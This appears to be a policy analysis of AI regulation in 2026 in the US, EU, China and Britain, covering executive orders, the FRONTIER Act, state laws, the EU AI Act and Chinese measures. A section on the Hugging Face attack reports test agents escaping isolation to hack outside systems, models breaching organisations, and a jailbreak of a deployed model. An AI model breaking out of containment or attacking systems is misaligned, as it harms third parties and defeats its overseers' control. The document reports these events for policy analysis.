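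Federal agencies had until 1 August to design the review, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. By September they had a framework, but the administration kept it confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations, from the free-market R Street Institute to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish it. They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller ones, and that Congress needed to see it before writing a law. Until the framework is published, outsiders also cannot tell what the government looks for in a model or what happens if it finds a problem.

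### The controls on Anthropic's models

About two weeks after the June order, the administration showed that it could also force a model off the market. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) in Anthropic's Fable 5. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Amodei refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify withdrawing both models from everyone. The administration then imposed export controls on both.

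Export controls limit what foreigners may receive, and they can cover foreign employees of an American company. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users and staff in real time, so it removed public access to both models worldwide. A legal technology company with developers in Canada sued, saying the controls threatened its existence. Four House members from both parties asked the Commerce Department what legal basis it had for the controls.

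White House officials first told WIRED that they would let the models return only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could get round its safeguards. Security experts said such a guarantee might be impossible. After two weeks of negotiation, the Commerce Department let federal agencies, national laboratories and about 100 vetted American companies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, and Anthropic said it had blocked the jailbreak.

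The administration stopped Anthropic's model within days, without a new law and over the company's objections. This counts against the claim that the government has no power to stop a dangerous model. But the power had an odd limit, since a company that could reliably tell Americans from foreigners might have kept selling to Americans. The administration also hadn't published a standard that Anthropic could have met beforehand. Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's AI Action Plan, said the government's requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself". Ball was about to join OpenAI, which had its own interest in the matter, but he had no obvious reason to embarrass the administration.

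Later in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted organisations, and OpenAI complied without a formal order. Altman wrote to staff that this was not how the company preferred to release models. Anthropic's example may have made the request harder to refuse.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In September the administration returned to voluntary promises. On the 29th, executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In an order that day, Trump had told the executive branch to use the term "Super Intelligence" for AI. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page accord with four commitments. Each company will monitor its models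 during training and use, keep an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee both.

Biden had obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in July and September 2023. The 2026 accord is more specific about auditing, but it has no penalties and says only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". The companies will also meet regularly to set standards, which could expose them to antitrust claims. Private plaintiffs have already sued them for allegedly coordinating the pace of AI development.

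On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days to report to Trump, so its deadline would be around 1 February 2027. *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, says that at its first meeting, in mid-October, the group adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. The charter also proposes examining whether companies should be legally required to report security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards to the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

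Trahan objected that the group had no lasting strategy authorized by Congress. The group's report could still matter, because it should arrive about a month after the new Congress first meets. If it recommended a duty to report breaches, Democrats would have at least one proposal that the president's advisers supported.

The government has been bolder about adopting AI than about restraining it. In January 2026 the Pentagon told its staff to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, according to *The 30-Day problem*, a blog post by Enow, a public policy student at Oxford. In June Trump told military and intelligence agencies to speed up their use of AI and to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly restrict lawful government use. An administration can move quickly as a customer because it is instructing its own employees and spending money it already has. But 30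 days is little time to find a new model's faults, and AI companies had trouble controlling their own agents in 2026 even though they had much longer to study them.

### One bill in Congress

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required companies such as OpenAI and Google to publish safety plans, submit to independent audits twice a year and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. For three years, it would also have blocked state laws on how companies develop models.

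In the House, a bill can go to every committee with authority over part of it. This one also covered research funding, school curricula and worker training, so as many as eight committees might have had a claim on it. Obernolte and Trahan therefore divided it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved 11 bills from the package in July. Obernolte and Trahan put the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. They introduced it on 23 July, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

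Dividing the draft helped the parts that few people opposed, but it left the safety rules to pass on their own. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the Utah bill. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Most of Winter and Bullock's proposals lack this power to stop a company. Because the power covers internal use, it could also apply to an experiment that never leaves the laboratory.

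By 17 September none of the bills had reached the House floor. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". He hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a recombined package in December. House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ended after the elections. A group of 107 Democrats asked him to cancel the recess and hold votes on AI safeguards.

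Preemption was the hardest issue. Technology companies wanted a single set of national rules, and the bill would have barred states for three years from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the ban, warning that companies would use it to get state measures struck down in court, Broadband Breakfast reports.

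The elections gave Trahan less reason to compromise. On 19 November she published an outline of a new version with "floor preemption", under which a federal law overrides weaker state laws but leaves stronger ones in place. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. By the end of November she had not released the full text.

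The new version might pass a Democratic House more easily, but it gives companies less in exchange for audits. If stronger state laws survive, companies will still have to follow each of them as well as the federal law. The bill will also need some Republican votes in the Senate, and preemption was the main thing Democrats could offer in exchange.

All of these bills lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January. The 11 that passed the Science Committee will have to start again, seven months after the first draft.

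The same Congress took much less time to pass a long and complicated bill to speed up federal permits for energy and infrastructure. Senators unveiled the nearly 500-page bill in September. The Senate passed it in November by 62 votes to 33 and the House on 1 December by 249 to 176, according to KUNC's *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk* (2026). It would speed up approval of projects on federal land, including data centres. On 3 December it was on its way to Trump, who had said he would sign it (HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026)).

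Senators had negotiated the permitting bill at length before unveiling it, so the work took longer than three months. The House then passed the Senate's text without changes. Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the House Rules Committee, complained that the bill had skipped the usual hearings and markups, the sessions in which committees amend a bill (Neenan 2026, *Senate Permitting Package Teed Up for House Floor Vote*). Committee rules therefore slow a bill only if leaders choose to follow them. Industry groups, the president and the Republican leadership supported the permitting bill, whereas Johnson and Trump were both wary of AI rules.

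### State laws

California and New York each took about nine months to turn a bill on frontier AI into law. California's legislature began work on SB 53 in January 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, so companies had only three months to prepare. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for avoiding catastrophes and report critical safety incidents to the state.

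Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. It imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers had to register from November 2026, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). Illinois has also passed a frontier law, SB 315, which goes further by requiring safety audits. A similar federal duty may add little to the costs of companies that already have to hire an auditor for Illinois.

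These laws passed quickly partly because they require little. Most frontier companies already wrote safety plans, and a report costs much less than a delayed release. In autumn 2024 Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill that would have made companies take precautions against catastrophic harm. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires them to describe their precautions.

Trump has tried to override state AI laws without a federal statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a spending bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws were "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. EPIC, a civil liberties group,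 says that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override them, and the courts had not settled the question by the end of November.

States can change their laws without waiting for a court ruling. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on AI systems that make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. The legislature postponed the law, then replaced it before it ever applied to anyone. Governor Jared Polis signed the weaker replacement, which is based mainly on notices to consumers, in May 2026, weeks before the original was due to take effect. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department had sued by then, but no court had ruled, Broadband Breakfast reports.

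Some state politicians are still pursuing AI laws despite federal opposition. Doug Fiefia, whose Utah bill failed after the White House attacked it, beat a sitting senator from his own party in June with almost 70% of the vote. He plans to reintroduce the bill next session (Keith). Democrats also gained six governorships in November and full control of six more states. So the next laws on frontier AI may well come from states, unless Congress overrides them first.

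### The attack on Hugging Face

The fastest laws of the past century followed shocks, so the July attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of whether an AI accident can also lead to fast legislation. OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks when, between 11 and 13 July, agents that were supposed to be isolated worked together to break into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026). In a report published on 26 August, METR (2026) estimated that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

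There were other such cases. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations* (2026). In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites. Nobody is known to have died in these incidents.

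By early December, 20 weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure, Congress had enacted nothing aimed at such attacks. California signed laws in October to validate AI auditors, which may help other states and Congress require audits. The FRONTIER Act came a week after the disclosure, but its authors had published most of the ideas in June.

The other responses were announcements, investigations and bills. Trump announced the accord and the Force, and the Justice Department created its own task force in November to protect American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraudsters (Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*). Members of Congress proposed several responses:

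- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and separately Trahan, would let people sue the operators and developers of AI agents that hack them.
- Representative Josh Gottheimer would have the federal standards institute write security standards for organisations that use agents.
- Representative Ted Lieu's bill would make companies able to shut their systems down, and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophes.
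- Sanders and Casar introduced their ban on superintelligence in September.

The last bill defines superintelligence partly by a system's ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. OpenAI's agents have already entered secured systems without permission, so the ban might cover models that companies already have, depending on how many of the criteria a system must meet.

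After the incidents, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal also pressed for a vote on their older bill for a federal programme to evaluate AI systems, writing that agent swarms had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Congress left for its recess without voting on the bill.

California's SB 53 was in force during the attack, but OpenAI may not have had to report it. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and its broader category of catastrophic harm requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Another provision covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Legislators wrote these definitions before anyone had seen an incident like the one in July, which is the kind of problem Collingridge described.

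Congress passed the Patriot Act and the drug amendments in less time than has passed since the attack, but Sarbanes–Oxley took eight months and a second scandal. Eight months from the attack would be the middle of March 2027, so it is too early to say that the attack will produce no law, though it did not produce one quickly. Unlike thalidomide, the attack had no victims whom the public could picture. The companies that looked responsible could describe it as a test that went wrong, and the people who schedule votes in Congress did not want one.

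### What the elections change

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate. Voters named AI and data centres in exit polls and approved more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres. This may not be a mandate for rules on frontier models, because people who dislike a data centre are often worried about electricity bills or water, and Reuters attributes the election result mainly to the cost of living and the war with Iran (Business Standard's *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses*).

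Oversight will change most quickly because committee chairs can issue subpoenas without Trump's consent. Democrats have said they will investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and they could demand documents such as the evidence on automated research that Anthropic kept private. They can also block some of the president's nominees and use spending negotiations to pressure him (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*).

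Rivalry between House committees has continued despite the change of majority. Lieu and others wanted a special House committee on AI, which could consider a large bill whole instead of having it divided among eight committees. Some incoming chairs are lobbying against it to protect their authority. More than two dozen members have formed an AI safety caucus that will advise Congress when a system malfunctions, but a caucus cannot send a bill to the floor.

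Even if every Democrat votes in favor, most bills need four Republican votes to end debate in the Senate. Trump could also veto a bill. On election night he posted a picture of a cap with "VETO" on it, though he later told Politico that he did not want to spend two years vetoing everything (Long Beach Post's *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep*). To override a veto, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump's term runs until 20 January 2029, which covers the whole two-year horizon.

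Under these conditions the Sanders–Casar ban is very unlikely to become law before 2029. A duty to report serious incidents has a better chance, because both the FRONTIER Act and Trump's own task force have taken up the idea. So does federal money for testing, since Congress could include it in a spending bill that Trump wanted for other reasons. Supporters of tighter chip controls are trying the same approach with the annual defence bill. An audit requirement is harder to predict. Companies promised audits in the accord, but they may prefer a promise they can interpret themselves to a law.

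Solender cites several large bipartisan laws as responses to crises. The ones on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns passed in 2021 and 2022, when one party controlled both chambers and the presidency. From 2027 government will be divided, as it was when Congress passed Sarbanes–Oxley. Trump may be less willing than Bush was to sign a bill he dislikes, but Republican senators who face voters in 2028 may not want to explain why they blocked rules after another attack.

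If Congress started again in January 2027 and worked as fast as California did, it would pass a law in October 2027 that would apply from January 2028. At New York's pace, the law would apply from about October 2028, shortly before the horizon ends. If it took 36 months, like the testing law in the earlier example, it would not apply until January 2030. A law that requires new tests and independent auditors would probably take longer than one that mostly requires companies to publish their plans.

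The government could use the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act sooner, as soon as the president signed the law, because it wouldn't have to wait for companies to change anything. But the commerce secretary would decide whether to use it, and until January 2029 the secretary would answer to Trump. In June 2026 his administration took two models off the market and put them back within weeks, and it could be just as unpredictable with a clearer legal power.

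## What the European Union, China and the United Kingdom have done about AI since 2023

An EU law has required frontier companies to assess the dangers of their models since August 2025. The US Congress failed to pass a federal law in 2026 that would have required the same. China has required AI companies to put their services through a government security assessment since 2023. Britain has built a leading government laboratory for testing frontier models but has not passed a law on them.

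OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. China's rules for such services began to apply eight and a half months later. The EU's duties on companies that make the underlying models began to apply 32 months after the release. Britain has no such duties four years after the release, though it announced a team to study frontier models within the first five months.

### The EU's single law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour, and set duties for "high-risk" ones, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. A general-purpose model fits this scheme badly, because it can do all of these things and its developer may not know which of them a customer will use it for.

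The European Parliament added duties for the makers of such models in June 2023, more than two years after the proposal. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the duties with codes of conduct. The French and German governments hoped that their countries' young AI companies, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha respectively, would catch up with American ones. After three days of bargaining in December, legislators kept the duties but applied the heaviest ones only to the largest models. Every developer has to document its model and summarise its training data. If a model took more than 10^25 computing operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, the law presumes that it poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must then also test it for dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

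The AI Act would have been a worse law on frontier models if the EU had passed it within two years, because the Commission's first draft hardly covered them.

| Stage of the AI Act | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | June 2024 | 38 |
| In force | August 2024 | 39 |
| Bans on certain uses apply | February 2025 | 45 |
| Duties on general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 51 |
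| The Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 63 |
| Duties on most high-risk systems apply | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 79 |
| Duties on high-risk systems inside products apply | August 2028 (originally August 2027) | 87 |

Until 2 August 2026, a year after the duties on AI models took effect, the Commission could not investigate companies, order changes or impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed.

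### The postponement of 2026

In July 2025 more than 45 companies, including Airbus, Mistral and the chip-machine maker ASML, asked the Commission to postpone the AI Act by two years. A Commission spokesperson answered, "There is no grace period. There is no pause", according to The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025). On 19 November the Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, as part of a package of amendments to EU digital law known as the omnibus.

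The amendments to the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, just over eight months after they were proposed and six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun to apply (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The approaching date probably helped the amendments pass quickly, because missing it would have forced companies to follow rules that the EU had already decided to delay. The amendments delayed the duties by 16 months for most high-risk systems and by 12 months for those built into products such as toys and lifts. About half of the two-year horizon will therefore pass before a European company has to follow the Act's rules for a hiring system.

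Fear of falling behind was one reason for the delay. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the wider aim as simpler rules that make the EU more competitive in technology. There was also a practical problem, because technical bodies had not finished the standards that companies would use to comply. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the Commission wanted the duties to start 6 or 12 months after standards or official guidelines became available, with a latest date for each group. The final law makes those latest dates the fixed start dates. The missing standards made some delay hard to avoid, and worry about competitiveness probably made it easy to win votes for a long one.

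The omnibus did not change the timetable for the rules on frontier models, although the companies had criticised those rules too in their letter. So the EU, afraid of losing the AI race, mostly postponed rules on uses such as recruitment and lending, which have little to do with who builds the most capable model.

Legislators also used the omnibus to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Commission had not proposed this ban. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X, Musk's social network, over such images from its Grok tool, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The ban began to apply on 2 December. The EU can therefore bind companies within 11 months of a scandal if legislators are already considering a suitable bill, much as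 the thalidomide story helped Kefauver's drug bill.

### Brussels asks its first questions

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, three weeks after the office gained its powers, but Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set of requests, the office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor use. In the other, it required more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data to provide them and to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules.

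OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' attacks on other organisations before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies then handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

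A request for information is the mildest of the office's powers. The office can go on to evaluate a model itself, demand changes, restrict the model's access to the European market and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By early December the Commission had not announced any of these further steps against OpenAI or Anthropic. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months, four of which have now passed, would probably set the tone for years.

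The office may lack the staff to do much more. Its unit for evaluating models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and the office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts. According to Uuk's summary, an open letter to EU leaders in November said that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

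Enforcement could also anger Washington. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law in 2026, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

The AI Act also may not cover the incidents that the office is asking about. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told Euronews that this leaves OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests outside the law. The Commission could reply that a developer's duty to reduce systemic risk covers the whole life of a model, so coverage may depend on whether the models in the tests were already on sale in Europe. If the lawyers are right, the first comprehensive law on AI does not cover the pre-release stage, where automated research would happen.

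### What EU leaders expect from AI

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, adopted a very short timeline before most heads of government did. In 2025 she told a conference on the EU budget that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, and that "now we expect this to happen already next year". Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) quote the remark in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, but they think artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful mental work, could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier.

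The Commission has not based its planning on the date its president gave. Negele and colleagues found no European strategy that addressed the economic, military and diplomatic effects of AGI together, and their main recommendation was that von der Leyen commission a report on how to prepare. They also estimated that Europe hosted 5% of the world's AI computing power and that its companies were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier.

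In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, von der Leyen asked for a slowdown. She told the European Parliament that the dangers of self-improving models were "becoming ever more apparent" and that she would invite the leading companies to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to pace frontier AI development, as Eunews' *AI and climate* (2026) reports. She also promised to work with Canada and Britain on model evaluation, verification and early warning. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) points out that her response to the hacking threat was limited to partnerships and a meeting.

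By 30 November von der Leyen was emphasising speed. She said that Europe "may be behind in building the frontier models" and needed to catch up, according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*. That day her envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, delivered a plan originally due in March 2027. The Greek edition of HuffPost reports that he brought it forward because AI was moving so fast, and that he warned Europe had only 12 to 18 months to speed up.

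Von der Leyen wants frontier companies to slow down, but she also wants the seven planned "gigafactories" in which European companies would train advanced models of their own. These goals are harder to combine than slowing frontier companies and getting hospitals to adopt AI faster, because hospital adoption and frontier development are different activities.

### China's narrow rules

China has regulated AI one kind of service at a time. Its rules for recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and its rules for synthetic images, voices and text, which Chinese law calls "deep synthesis", followed in January 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, drafted both before ChatGPT was released.

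The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. It issued the final text with six other government bodies in July, and the measures applied from 15 August, four months after the draft. A company that offers the public a generative service capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm, which in practice works like a licence. Baidu showed its chatbot, Ernie, to selected users in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, after the government approved it.

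The regulator made the measures milder in those four months. The draft had required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate, but the final version asked them to take effective steps to improve the data's quality. It also encourages innovation and exempts organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public. Chinese companies were then trying to catch up with OpenAI, and the government did not want its rules to stop them.

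The rules on human-like AI took a little longer. They cover companions and other services that imitate a person's character and form an emotional bond with the user. The regulator published a draft on 27 December 2025, and the rules took effect six and a half months later, on 15 July 2026. The draft would have required providers to remind users that they were talking to a machine, prompt them to take a break after two hours, and have a human take over if a user spoke of suicide. Two of the country's largest technology companies were switching off such features before the rules applied, the South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*.

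China can move this fast because its regulator can issue AI measures without a new vote in the legislature, under broad laws already passed on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The regulator uses the penalties in those laws and the register of algorithms it set up in 2022. It labels many measures "interim", which lets it publish an imperfect text and replace it later. Companies can comment on a draft, but they have little prospect of overturning a rule in court.

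The regulator also enforces its rules. In June 2025 it said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in a campaign that began that April. China's rules on generative AI had passed all four stages (enacted, in force, applied and enforced) before the EU's duties on models began to apply.

Those rules mostly concern what an AI service tells the public. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 kinds of risk for companies to test for, most of them about political content, discrimination, business secrets and personal rights. The rules do little about a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes from a test. Because the generative AI measures exempt work that a company doesn't offer to the public, a Chinese laboratory could automate its own research without passing an assessment. In its safety framework, China's cyberspace regulator has warned about loss of control, but companies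 don't have to follow the framework.

A general AI law could fill these gaps. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, and scholars published model texts. The State Council left the draft out of its 2025 plan, and the legislature has not passed such a law. Passing one takes years in China too. The Chinese government also needs one less than other governments do, because its agencies can already order a company to stop. A statute that set detailed duties would also be harder to relax if it slowed Chinese companies down.

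China may soon restrict the models themselves for another reason. Von der Leyen said in November that China had proposed in October to control exports of model parameters, or weights (TRT Haber's *AB hızla sanayide yapay zekayı kullanmayı planlıyor*). If the controls covered weights that anyone can download, they could end the publication of China's best models. That would slow the spread of dangerous abilities to criminals, although export controls are usually meant to keep a technology from rivals.

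### Britain's laboratory without a law

Britain hired experts before it decided on rules. In April 2023 the government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI models, and in June it appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to run it. On 2 November, just over six months after the announcement, the government turned the taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute, during the summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The institute has kept growing since, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

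Ministers could set up the institute quickly because a unit inside a government department needs no statute. But without a statute, the institute has no legal powers over companies. It cannot make a developer hand over a model, answer a question, repair a fault or delay a release. Leading companies agreed at Bletchley that governments could test their models before release, but in April 2024 Politico reported that several had yet to give the institute that access. Later that year, the institute and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their public release.

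Companies have reason to cooperate because they get skilled testers at no charge, some of whom know things about weapons and cyberattacks that a private company cannot easily learn. The institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it had tested, and a developer told privately about a weakness can fix it before criminals find it. But relying on consent is least reliable when testing is most important, because a company has the strongest reason to refuse when it expects its model to fail, or when it cannot risk a delay because a competitor is about to release a similar one.

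Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's plans for new laws, said that ministers would "seek to establish" suitable legislation but named no AI bill. In early 2025 newspapers reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay close to the new Trump administration. Later that year ministers spoke of a broader bill that would also cover copyright and therefore take longer.

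The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI, 27 months after the party's promise. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. Andy Burnham is now asking the G20 for a compact on frontier AI companies, which the UK does not regulate.

British ministers were worried more about losing American investment and goodwill than about competing with China. No British company was competing with DeepSeek to build the best model, so rivalry with China cannot explain much of this delay. The AI race may put pressure on a middle-sized country mainly through its ally.

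### Speed, revision and reach

| | EU | China | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| From first draft to first binding duty on generative AI or the models behind it | 51 months | 4 months (2023 measures) | No such duty |
| From the release of ChatGPT to that duty | 32 months | 8.5 months | – |
| Who can revise the rules | Parliament and Council; the Commission alone for some details | The regulator | No rules to revise |
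| Fastest notable revision or addition | Omnibus, 8 months | Human-like AI rules, 6.5 months | The institute can change its tests at once |
| What it can do to a frontier developer | Demand information, evaluate models, fine, restrict sales in the EU | Refuse or withdraw permission to serve the Chinese public | Ask for access |
| Cover for experiments inside a company | Disputed | Mostly none | None |

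The table makes the EU look slower than it would be if it started now. Its 51 months include more than two years in which the proposal had few rules for general-purpose models. The duties applied 26 months after Parliament's amendments of June 2023, which is still longer than the two-year horizon. The Commission can also make some changes without repeating the whole process. It can alter the computing threshold unless Parliament or the Council objects, and it can approve a revised code of practice. These powers deal with the fixed-threshold problem that worries Winter and Bullock. They would not help if the lawyers are right about research, because only legislators can change what the Act exempts. Even at the speed of the omnibus, such an amendment would take eight months after the Commission proposed it.

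China can regulate quickly partly because of features a democracy would not want to copy, such as weak courts and a regulator that answers to the ruling party. But it also uses ordinary delegation, in which a legislature passes a broad law in advance and an agency fills in the details when a new product appears. The US Commerce Department did much the same with chips in November, when it used existing export law to bind companies within four days. American courts could still rule that the department went too far, and Chinese companies have no real equivalent of that check.

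The EU's AI rules reach beyond its own industry because they cover anyone who sells a model in Europe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have to give up a very large market to escape them. But the AI Office's strongest sanction, barring a model from that market, would not stop an American company from training the model at home or using it for research. It would also deprive European hospitals and companies of the product. Von der Leyen complained in November that reliance on foreign AI leaves Europe "at the mercy of others", citing the American controls that cut off Anthropic's models abroad in June. Companies may doubt that the Commission would bar a leading model, since doing so would cut Europeans off in a similar way.

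China has more control over the frontier developers in its territory than the EU has over those in California, but it has used that control mainly to regulate what their products tell users. Britain's institute may understand frontier models better than either regulator, and it could tell ministers within weeks that a new model was dangerous. Ministers would then have to persuade the company, ask Washington for help or start drafting the bill they promised in 2024.
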